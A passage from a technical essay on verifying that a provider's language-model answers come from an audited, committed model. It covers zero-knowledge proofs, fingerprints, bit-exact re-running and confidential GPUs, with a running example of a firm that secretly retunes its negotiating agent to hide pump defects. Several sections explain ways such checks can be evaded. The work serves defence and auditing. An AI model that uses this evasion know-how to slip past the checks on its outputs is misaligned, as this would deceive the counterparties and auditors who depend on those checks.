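3. B checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which agrees with step 1.
4. B picks t = 4 at random. The polynomial gives g(4) = 144, which is 47 modulo 97.
5. B obtains W's extension at row 2 and column 4, which is 9, and H's at row 4 and column 3, which is 16, and checks that 9×16 = 144.

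Suppose A claims 51 for the last entry. C(2, 3) becomes 106, or 9 modulo 97. The honest polynomial now fails step 3 because its two values add up to 3, not 9, so A has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree for at most two values of t, so a false polynomial passes the check at a random t with probability at most 2/97. A can reach that limit with 93 + 87t + 27t², whose two values add up to 9 and which matches the honest polynomial at t = 2 and t = 3. At t = 4 it gives 0, but B computes 47, so the check fails.

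A can also get away with a false claim if the row point or the column point is 0, because the true and false products have the same extension there. This happens for about 2% of random choices. Real systems reduce both chances by drawing from a much larger set of numbers, or field. Sable's has about 2¹²⁴ elements. Larger matrices need more rounds like steps 2 to 4, one for each doubling of the shared dimension, so a dimension of 8,192 needs 13 rounds. With Sable's field, the chance that a false claim survives all 13 is below one in 10³⁵.

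Sumcheck also requires little computation from A. Passing 4,096 tokens through one of Qwen2.5-32B's larger weight matrices, 5,120 by 27,648, takes about 580 billion multiplications. The work of proving the product grows only with the sizes of the two tables being multiplied, which together have about 160 million entries.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses a simpler test for the same purpose. B picks a random number z and weights the product's entries by powers of z. With z = 2, the total is 19 + 2×22 + 4×43 + 8×50 = 635. A can get the same total without the product. The weighted sums of W's columns are 13 and 18, those of H's rows are 17 and 23, and 13×17 + 18×23 = 635. If A claims 51 for the last entry, the first total becomes 643 and the two no longer match.

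### Why the opening binds the weights

In step 5, B needs two numbers that it cannot calculate. The 16 is a claim about H, the output of the layer before. A proves it in the same way, one layer further down, and this continues back to the prompt, which B already has. The 9 is a claim about the weights. To prove it, A must open the commitment, which means showing that the extension of the weights behind the published string equals 9 at that point.

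The opening ties the answer to the weights A committed to in January. Without it, A would show only that some weights gave the answer. Suppose A has retuned its agent by changing the weight 4 to 5, and then runs everything honestly with the new weights. The product is now [[19, 22], [50, 58]], and C(2, 3) is 120. A sends (5 + 3t)(8 + 2t), and B's check that 40 + 80 = 120 passes, because these weights did produce this result. At t = 4 the polynomial gives 272, or 78 modulo 97. But B takes W's value from the January commitment, which opens to 9, while the retuned weights would need 17. Since 9×16 is 47 modulo 97, not 78, the proof fails.

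Openings use an operation called folding. Folding a list with a number r replaces each neighbouring pair a, b with (1−r)a + rb. If the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, folding them with 4 gives 5, 7, and folding those with 2 gives 9, the value that B wanted.

To let B check the folding without seeing all the weights, Sable first encodes them with a Reed–Solomon code. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, computes the polynomial at twice as many points as there are weights, and builds the Merkle tree over the results. Two different sets of weights give results that differ in more than half the places. Sampling a few of the 32 billion weights directly would almost certainly miss a single altered one, but after the encoding a handful of random places is enough to expose it. A commits to the shorter list after every second fold, and B checks at 153 random places that each list follows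 from the one before. In practice A folds with new random numbers, and one more sumcheck connects the result to the point that B asked about.

### Tables for rounding and softmax

Sums and products cannot express rounding directly. Suppose the stand-in has to divide 1,000 by 32 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives 31. A supplies the result c and shows that 1,000 + 16 − 32c lies between 0 and 31. For c = 31 the value is 24, which passes. Both c = 30 and c = 32 fail, because they give 56 and −8.

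The test stops working if the numbers exceed the prime. With c = 1 the value is 984, which is 14 modulo 97, so the false claim that 1,000/32 rounds to 1 would pass. Solberg therefore works out how large each quantity can get at every step and adds checks that keep it below the prime. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the sums of products in an ordinary layer stay below about 540 million.

To show that a number lies between 0 and 31, A shows that it appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 31. Proof systems handle most of the awkward steps in this way, including softmax, the function that turns scores into shares. A model uses softmax in every layer to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, and its formula contains exponentials. The stand-in replaces them with a table that the public knows. A small version could list four distances from the highest score with their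 shares, before scaling:

| Distance from the highest score | Share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

Four tokens with scores of 20, 19, 19 and 17 are 0, 1, 1 and 3 below the highest score, so their shares are 8, 3, 3 and 0. A cannot understate the highest score, because some distance would then be negative. Modulo a prime, a negative number becomes a very large one, which has no row in the table.

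A still has to prove that each of its pairs comes from the table, and it would be slow to do so pair by pair. LogUp, the method that Sable uses, handles all of them with one equation. B picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into distance + 10 × share. The table's rows become 80, 31, 12 and 3. B then picks another random number Z and checks that

sum of 1/(Z − a) over all lookups a = sum of m(v)/(Z − v) over all table rows v

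where m(v) is the number of times that A says it used row v. In the example, both sides are 1/(Z−80) + 2/(Z−31) + 1/(Z−3). If A raised one of the shares from 3 to 4, to make the model attend more to that token, the lookup would become 41. The left side would contain 1/(Z−41), the table has no row to match it, and the two sides would differ for almost every Z. A must commit to its lookups and counts before B picks either random number.

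The equation can hold even when some lookups are false. Modulo 97, 97 copies of a false lookup add up to 97/(Z−41), which is zero, so A could get a false lookup accepted by repeating it 97 times. The number of lookups must therefore stay below the prime. Proving 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime, so Solberg splits them into groups of about a billion and gives each group its own counts.

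Wang also uses tables for softmax and similar functions, with 65,536 rows each. Matrix products take little computation to prove, but each rounding and each softmax entry adds numbers to the commitment and lookups to the proof, so the non-linear steps account for much of the proving work.

A also uses lookup tables to prove which token it had to output. Under greedy decoding, A subtracts every other token's score from the chosen token's score and uses the tables to show that none of the differences is negative.

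### Proofs that anyone can check later

In the example, B supplied all the random numbers. This convinces B, but not an arbitrator, who cannot tell whether B picked them at random or agreed on them with A beforehand. Having B supply them would also be slow, since a Sable proof uses about a million random numbers.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces B's choices with a hash. A hashes the public statement and everything it has committed to so far, and uses the result as the next random number. Anyone who receives the proof can recompute the hashes and rerun the checks. A cannot choose a convenient number, because any change to the earlier messages changes the hash. A hashes the weight commitment and the text at the start, so it cannot attach a finished proof to a different answer.

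But A can now retry in private as often as it likes. With the prime 97, a false polynomial passes at most twice in 97 attempts, so A could keep making harmless changes to its messages and expect to succeed after about 50 tries. Larger fields make this impractical. Solberg puts the error of Sable's interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, so 2⁶⁴ attempts would give A a chance of about 2⁻³⁹, or one in 550 billion. Solberg's figure includes a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which places it has to open. Solving it takes about a billion hashes, which slows each retry. Song allows for the same 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims for a chance below 2⁻⁴⁰.

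Some proof systems, such as the older Groth16, need somebody to generate public parameters from secret numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Both Wang's system and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* avoid such a setup. Otherwise, B would have to trust the people who ran the setup instead of a chip maker.

### Keeping the weights closed

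A proof of this kind is not secret by default. When A opened W's extension as 9, B learned an equation about the weights:

3w₁ − 4w₂ − 6w₃ + 8w₄ = 9

Four such equations from different proofs would normally reveal all four weights. A real model has billions of weights, but a popular service would also produce millions of proofs.

Zero-knowledge systems mix random numbers into the values that B sees, and A commits to those random numbers in advance. B can still check that the masked values fit together, but each equation now contains an unknown that B cannot remove. Formally, a system is zero-knowledge if a program without the weights could produce a file that B could not tell apart from a real proof. The program may choose B's random numbers ahead of time. A cannot do this, so A cannot use the program to cheat. Because the program works without the weights, a real proof reveals nothing about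 them beyond what the public statement already does.

The masking protects the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Random numbers mixed into a Reed–Solomon code hide the weights only while outsiders have seen fewer places in the code than there are random numbers, and every proof reveals more places. Solberg reports that FlashProve's commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. After that, A would need to publish a new commitment, and B would want evidence that it hides the same weights as the old one. Song's design opens the weights inside the proof, where B does not see them, so the same commitment should work for any number of proofs.

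Song has also found a leak that masking does not stop. Suppose A serves the floating-point model but proves the calculation of its integer stand-in. On some prompts the two choose different tokens, and A cannot produce a proof. These mismatches depend on the hidden numbers inside the model, so a customer who sends many prompts and notes which answers arrive without a proof gradually learns something about those numbers. Song instead checks the floating-point calculation itself, with a tolerance for rounding, so that an honest provider can almost always produce a proof. The design aims for at most one failure in about a million answers.

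Keeping the weights secret may not be enough for A either, because a model's size and layout are also valuable. Song also wants to hide the number of layers, the width and the number formats, but the current version of the design still reveals a model's rough shape.

### From image classifiers to whole answers

The sumcheck protocol dates from 1992, and researchers first applied it to networks that classify images. zkCNN (2021) proved the convolutions in such networks, the operations that slide a small filter across an image. ZKML (2024) translates a model into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. It accepts many kinds of model, but Wang puts its proving time for a small language model at about an hour on a CPU.

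zkLLM, also from 2024, put together most of the pipeline above. It combined sumcheck for the matrix products with lookups for the other functions, and added a special protocol for attention. According to Solberg, it proved models with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes per inference. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved an inference of GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times as fast as ZKML. Much of the gain came from merging the checks on non-linear layers so that there are fewer of them.

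The scope of these proofs is open to dispute. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that proves a single token, and zkLLM as a method for particular components, such as softmax. An agent's message can easily run to 300 tokens, which would take about two hours to prove at 25 seconds each.

DeepProve covers every token of an answer by proving that the finished sequence is correct. The scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so one pass over the prompt and the answer gives all the scores, and A proves that each token was the right choice given its scores. Gailly and colleagues point out that imitating the serving program token by token would make the proof grow with the square of the length, or else require a lot of extra computation to imitate a computer's memory. They report 174 tokens per minute for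 GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, with checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. At that speed the 300 tokens would take less than two minutes on GPT-2. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Wang's NanoZK splits the proof by layer instead. Each layer gets its own proof that its output follows from its input and the committed weights. A commits to the values at each boundary and chains the hashes, so each layer's output has to match the next layer's input. Many machines can then prove one answer in parallel, and each proof takes a few kilobytes, or about 83 in total for a model with 12 layers. The chance that a false proof passes adds up over the layers, but for 32 layers it is still around 3×10⁻³⁷. An auditor with little time could check only the layers where changes matter most, but Wang warns that this weakens the guarantee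 if A can predict which ones, because A could then retune only the layers that nobody checks.

Wang proved complete layers with NanoZK only up to a width of 128, where each took about 94 seconds on a CPU. GPT-2 has a width of 768, and the figure of 68 seconds per layer at that width is a projection for a GPU. At that rate, proving its 12 layers in sequence would take about 14 minutes. NanoZK may well scale as Wang expects, but the evidence for DeepProve is stronger.

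*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, made of reusable proofs for single operations, which a developer can combine for a new architecture without designing a proof from scratch. This could matter because architectures change every few months. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* also proves a model in small pieces, but it then merges the proofs. Each new proof shows that two smaller proofs were checked correctly, and the merging repeats until only one proof remains. The size of the final proof does not depend on the size of the model. Solberg plans a similar outer layer for Sable, since an ordinary customer would not want to download a proof of more than 100 megabytes.

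### Proving only the active experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights and uses about 4% of them for each token.

An idle expert contributes nothing to the answer, so the proof can leave it out without weakening B's assurance. But the proof must then cover the router's decision, or A could send tokens to experts that take less compute or are more convenient. Suppose four experts have router scores 5, 9, 7 and 2, and each token uses two experts. A names 7 as the threshold and proves that exactly two experts are selected, that both score at least 7, and that the others score less. Sable does this for all 128 experts, with a rule for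 ties. Another sumcheck links each selected expert to its place in the commitment, so A cannot use one expert's weights in place of another's.

FlashProve takes the most advantage of this. Anthropic's team tested it on Maverick. Pogorelec reports that the prover uses only the roughly 17 billion weights active for each token and passes them through a single GPU one layer at a time. Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time per active weight and token than Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B, though with shorter texts. Sable opens every column of weights in every proof, whether or not the answer used them.

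Song also makes the prover's work depend only on the weights that an answer uses, and aims to hide which experts those were, because the choice reveals something about the prompt and the model. In the published test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the proof used public weights, so the test does not show that the method would protect a secret model of this kind.

Each of the two largest systems has a drawback for firm A. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only the next token after a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of the answer, but against a looser standard than always choosing the highest-scoring token. Sable proves every token, the random draws and the stopping point, but as built it would gradually reveal the weights.

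## The case for cheaper checks

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to catch every false claim. Cheaper methods let some through but deter cheating with penalties. The provider supplies evidence with each answer, the verifier checks a few answers without the provider knowing in advance which ones, and the provider loses money if a check fails. Suppose a provider saves one cent per answer by running a 4-bit copy of the model, and the verifier checks one answer in a thousand. If the penalty for each false answer caught is more than ten dollars, the provider loses money on average by using the copy.

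Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the chance of catching a provider that cheats on a share p of its answers when the verifier checks k of them at random:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one answer in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks find at least one false answer 96% of the time, whether the provider served a million answers or a billion.

Firm A, however, wants to cheat in one negotiation. If one answer in 100,000 is false, the same 3,200 checks find it about 3% of the time. If the sale is worth two million dollars to A and one answer in a thousand is checked, the penalty would have to be two billion dollars to deter A. So B needs A to leave evidence for every message, and needs somebody to check B's own conversation afterwards, rather than relying on random checks across all of A's customers.

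### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The last list is the final hidden state, from which the model computes its scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers for each token. Someone with the same weights can run the prompt and the answer through the model in one pass and get the same lists, apart from rounding differences. The provider can therefore record a summary of the hidden state as a fingerprint of the computation.

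*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses only the 128 largest values, because rounding mostly disturbs small ones, which are often what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values and their positions and finds the one polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through all 128 points. It stores the polynomial's coefficients, which take two bytes each. The fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full lists. The verifier recomputes the hidden state, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions, allowing for small differences.

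Ong and colleagues tried this with four models on 2,000 prompts. Every honest answer passed and every answer from a different model failed. Honest answers also passed when the two sides used different GPUs. Answers produced with three altered system prompts failed every time, including one prompt that told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty. A would be making a similar change by adding "avoid the subject of defects", and the check would expose it if the verifier knew which system prompt A was supposed to use. The method has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic because their results are too similar.

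In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) get a more sensitive fingerprint by multiplying the hidden state by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This shrinks thousands of numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distances between hidden states. Using two tokens, the method, Activation-DiFR, distinguished 4-bit copies from 16-bit originals with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It also sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

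Both fingerprints have a gap that matters a great deal to B. A can let the retuned agent write the message, then run the audited model over the finished text and record the fingerprint from that run. The fingerprint will match, because it shows only what the audited model computes when it reads the text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a seller who cheats to save money gains little, since it still has to run the correct model. I don't think that reply quite works even for sellers, because reading a finished text takes several times less computation than writing it. It also doesn't apply to A, which isn't trying to save on computing.

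### Checking the words against a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks the output tokens themselves. It relies on a common way of choosing tokens, used by vLLM among others, in which the seed produces a noise value for each candidate token. The program multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total.

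Suppose B asks whether the pump has known defects. The audited agent gives "Yes" a score of 5.0 and "No" a score of 4.0, the seed adds noise of 0.2 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 4.5, so the agent must answer "Yes". If A sends "No" instead, a verifier with the weights, the prompt and the seed finds a gap of 0.7 between the right token and the one A sent. Rounding in an honest run also causes mismatches, but mostly where two totals were nearly equal, so the gaps are small. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

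The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of known honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999. Storing the model's record of the conversation at 8 bits is a subtler shortcut and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The hardest case was Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of GPU types, where the standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

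A single changed word can disappear in an average over 300 tokens, so B's verifier should also look at the largest gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores emphasising rare large gaps were better at finding occasional errors, but they did not test a lightly retuned model like A's. An agent that behaves differently only when somebody mentions defects might produce ordinary gaps the rest of the time.

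These methods replace cryptographic soundness with the assumption that results vary less between honest machines than they would under any cheating worth doing. Someone has to decide which setups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the results about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from the honest baseline.

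### Who can check a closed model

A verifier needs the weights and the full prompt for all of these checks, and also needs the seed for Token-DiFR. Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders cannot use their methods on a provider with closed weights, which rules out B.

The auditor could do the check instead, since it has already tested the agent and could keep a copy. A would sign each message, with its fingerprint, when sending it. If B became suspicious, it would send the transcript to the auditor, A would supply the system prompt and the seed, and the auditor would run one pass and report whether the answer matched. B learns nothing about the weights. But B has to trust the auditor's report, and A has to trust the auditor to keep the weights safe for as long as disputes might arise.

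That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a negotiating agent. A company that lets no outsider hold its weights cannot use this arrangement. It would have to use trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs, perhaps only for a small share of its answers, as in *IMMACULATE* (2026).

### Re-running to the last bit

Statistical checks leave A some room to cheat, because the verifier has to accept small differences. Exact re-running would remove that room, but many people assume it is impossible on GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with greedy decoding, gave 80 different answers.

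The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. If a computer rounds each result to two significant digits, it gets 100 for 100 + 4 + 4 when it adds from left to right, but 110 when it adds the two fours first. A GPU splits each long sum into pieces and combines them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together).

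Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that this order is normally fixed once those conditions are fixed. In tests with unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, repeated runs agreed to the last bit when Cankaya held these five things constant:

1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the number format actually served
3. the way the work was split across several GPUs
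4. the versions of all the software
5. the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a model is serving customers, so the provider has to log one extra integer per step, or somewhat more if it reads prompts and writes answers in the same step. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

The exceptions came from programs that let parallel threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some routines for unpacking weights stored as small whole numbers. It caused Kimi-K2-Thinking to give different results on repeated runs, the only model in the tests to do so.

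A verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary CPU, including the approximations built into Nvidia's chips for exponentials and square roots. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced the feed-forward half of a layer exactly on four GPU types (A100, L40, L40S and H100). In the attention half, all 71 million intermediate values matched for a text of 4,000 tokens. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or some proprietary Nvidia routines that newer chips occasionally use for short texts.

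If re-running the model reproduces its results exactly, A can provide an ordinary hash of one late hidden state as evidence, and the check either passes or fails. The verifier still needs the weights, the prompt, the seed and the five conditions, so B would again need the auditor. A has no reason to misreport a condition, because the hashes would then usually differ. The remaining assumption is that A cannot predict which answers somebody will re-run.

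A still has a little room to choose its answer. It could run B's question at several batch sizes, get slightly different answers because of rounding, and send the one it likes best. Each version would pass. Software that gives the same result at any batch size would prevent this. *BlockLock* (2026) provides that within one fixed installation, though each GPU type counts as a separate installation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes matrix routines that give identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Cankaya sees a drawback, at least for inspectors who monitor a rival's data centre, because nobody can use the output to find hidden work in the batch if batch size doesn't affect the output.

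### Opening a few random paths

B might prefer a check that works without anyone else holding the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, keep the commitments of a zero-knowledge proof but drop most of the mathematics that follows:

1. A publishes a Merkle root of the weights, as before.
2. With each answer, A sends a Merkle root of the trace.
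3. B sends a random number, which picks one of the model's output values, then one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
4. At each stop, A opens the chosen value, all the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them. B redoes that one small calculation.

The last entry of the matrix product in the previous section was 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. If B's path lands there, A opens 50, the inputs 6 and 8, and the weights 3 and 4. B checks the sum, then moves to the 6 or the 8 and repeats the check one layer down. If A had changed the 4 to a 5, its trace would contain 58, but the January commitment would still open to 4, so the sum would come to 50 and the check would fail. If the path had landed on 19 or 22, B would have missed the change, because A didn't alter the weights used to compute those entries.

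Anchuri and colleagues compared this with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. They timed both on the same machine and took the size of zkLLM's proof from its paper:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| Time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Size of the proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The prover's time falls by a factor of more than 60,000 because A only hashes numbers it has already computed. B needs only the prompt, the answer and the commitment. But each proof exposes the weights along its path to B in plain form, so A would gradually reveal its model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a small zero-knowledge proof, which they have not built.

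The method's soundness depends on an assumption the researchers call trace separation, that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. They tested it with 25 texts on Llama-2-7B and its chat-tuned version, which have very similar weights. The activations differed in every layer, slightly in the early ones and about twenty times as much in the last. They also tried to forge the chat model's activations, and in about 3.5 million path tests, no forgery came close to the real values.

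I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiments measured how far false activations lie from the true ones, which B never sees. B only tests whether each value follows from the values below it. A could change a single value in an early layer and compute everything above it honestly with the committed weights. Most of the trace would then be far from the true one, but only one calculation would be wrong.

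If the widest layer has N values, one path catches a single altered value at most one time in N. With 4,096 values, B would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching it, or nearly 10 gigabytes of proof if the openings did not overlap. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim protection against a provider that runs a different model, and leave protection against arbitrary cheating by a language model's provider as an open problem. Their method should therefore deter a seller from giving thousands of customers a cheap substitute model, but I would not rely on it for A's one message about the defect.

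An arbitrator cannot use these proofs either, because B has to supply the random number after A commits. Otherwise, A's chance of escaping detection is high enough that it could retry in private until it drew a path that missed its cheating. Anchuri and colleagues offer a different protocol for disputes, in which two servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps in dispute until one remains, then recomputes only that step.

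### Secret checks on matrix products

In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the provider also commits to a trace and opens parts of it when challenged, but the verifier checks whole matrix products instead of single values. Beforehand, the verifier chooses a secret list of random numbers for each weight matrix. With the earlier weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the secret numbers 2 and 5, the verifier computes 2 times the first row plus 5 times the second and stores the result, 17 and 24.

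Later A claims that the inputs 5 and 7 gave the outputs 19 and 43. The verifier multiplies the outputs by its secret numbers, 2 and 5, and adds the results: 2×19 + 5×43 = 253. It does the same for the inputs with the stored numbers, 17 and 24: 17×5 + 24×7 = 253. The totals agree. With the retuned weight, the second output would be 50 and the first total would be 288. The verifier has to keep 2 and 5 secret because, if A knew them, it could claim the false outputs 24 and 41, which also give 253.

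This makes verification light enough to run on a CPU. According to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, a routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per challenged token. Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%, but the provider can otherwise serve the model on GPUs as usual.

The arithmetic inside attention does not reproduce exactly, so CommitLLM accepts small differences in the results. In tests on two smaller models, more than 99.8% of the values came within one step of the expected 8-bit number, and the worst was nine steps off. Cheating that stayed within that tolerance would pass. Routine checks also cover only a sample of the model's stored record of the earlier conversation, while a deeper audit covers all of it.

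CommitLLM is for open models, because the verifier computes its 17 and 24 from the published weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that a commitment to secret weights is no substitute, since nobody can do this calculation on a hash. A's auditor could compute the numbers from its own copy of the weights. Either way, A has to store the data behind each answer until the challenge period ends. If the pump fails two years later and B had not challenged the answer about defects, A will probably have no data left to open.

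## How much each method costs

Running a model on confidential GPUs reduces its speed by 1% to 40%, depending mostly on the software around the model. Making a zero-knowledge proof takes roughly 40 to 100 times as much computing as producing the answer. A company that handles millions of chats a day could not afford to prove every answer, but firm A might well be able to afford a proof for one pump sale.

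### Commands and copies between the CPU and the GPU

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports this result for a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Two researchers at Confidential.ai ran each workload twice on the same GPUs with identical copies of the model, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's Intel TDX protection between runs.

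MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its throughput (tokens generated per second across all users) on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lost 34% to 39% on a single GPU running the standard version of SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM.

Confidential mode is slower partly because a serving program passes work to the GPU in many small commands, each of which has to cross an encrypted channel. Sending a command takes about 15.7 microseconds in this mode, compared with 3.5 normally. vLLM sends about 185 commands for each step, in which the model writes one more token for every user, so the extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. With Qwen3.5-9B, the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the model wrote about a third fewer tokens per second.

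The extra 2.28 milliseconds stay the same however many users share the step. Only eight shared it in this test, and the study projects that on a busy service the extra time would fall from 50% of a normal step's time to about 15%. The provider can also record all of a step's commands in advance, so that the GPU replays them after a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, recording cut the time of a confidential step from 2.41 times that of a normal step to 1.04 times.

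SGLang loses time in another way. After every step, the CPU has to copy the new tokens from the GPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the copy passes through an encrypted buffer and the program waits for it, so in the heaviest test the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. The researchers wrote a patch that moves the copying to a separate thread, and Qwen2.5-72B then lost a median of 1.2% over ten mixes of prompt and answer length. Comparing this with the 39% loss exaggerates the effect of the patch, because Qwen2.5-72B is nine times the size of the model that lost 39%, and a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. In a more direct test on one GPU, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode.

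The standard releases did not include this patch in June 2026, so a provider who wanted the low figure had to run modified software. This means some extra work for A with whoever reviews the server for B, because the patched program has a different measurement from the standard release and someone has to read the changes.

### Traffic between GPUs

On four B200 GPUs, encrypting the traffic between chips reduced link bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The effect on users depends on how the provider divides the model. Providers commonly split every weight matrix across the GPUs, so each one computes part of every layer and they add up their partial results before starting the next. While processing a prompt, the GPUs exchange partial results for all its tokens at once and have to wait for them, so the lost bandwidth slows them down. It has little effect while they write the answer, because they then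 exchange results for only one token at a time.

Short answers therefore lose the most throughput. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when the answers had 256 tokens, 7.0% at 1,024 tokens and 1.1% at 2,048. The 1.1% figure comes from a single run. Five repeats with and without confidential mode showed losses of 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, which is where the 3% above comes from.

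An agent that writes 300 tokens at a time would be near the high-loss end of this range. A could reduce the loss by placing whole experts on different GPUs and giving each GPU its own conversations, which avoids most of the adding up. In tests of this setup on Qwen3.5-397B, the loss was 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.9% with prompts of about 32,000. That would suit a negotiation, where every message makes the next prompt longer.

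### The older H100

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on the previous generation of chips. Its tests used a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and sent requests at a fixed rate. Confidential mode cut the throughput of Mistral-7B by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 17%, from 994 to 820. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides each difference by the lower speed. The percentages here divide by the higher speed, as the Blackwell study does. Users waited 22% longer for the first token of an answer from Mistral-7B and 28% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

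With confidential mode, the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B also stopped rising sooner, at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential machine had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues advise providers to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity and then test with their own traffic.

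The study that reported a 15% to 17% loss did not measure where the time went, so its figures don't show how much a software patch would recover. A 2024 study of the H100 by Zhu and colleagues, which it cites, had already pointed to transfers between the CPU and the GPU as an important source of performance loss, and the Blackwell measurements agree. The 15% to 17% loss lies between the patched and unpatched results on the newer chips, and could come from the software, the older hardware or both.

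### Loading the weights

Bulk encryption adds time mainly when the model is being loaded. About one CPU core per GPU does the encrypting, and extra threads don't help. The Blackwell study reports loading speeds in confidential mode of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without it. Copying the 64 GB of Qwen2.5-32B onto a GPU would therefore take a little over one second normally and about 6 to 18 seconds in confidential mode.

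Slower model loading in confidential mode barely affects a server that loads its model once a day, but a provider who rotates several models through one GPU incurs the delay at every change. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues studied this second case on H100s in 2025. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, models swapped faster and throughput was higher without confidential mode. The Blackwell study did not time attestation or virtual machine startup.

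### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove inference on a 2,048-token text for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, using one Nvidia A100 GPU. Committing to the model, a one-time step, took another 986 seconds. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* cited zkLLM as evidence that zero-knowledge checking was still thousands of times slower than plain inference.

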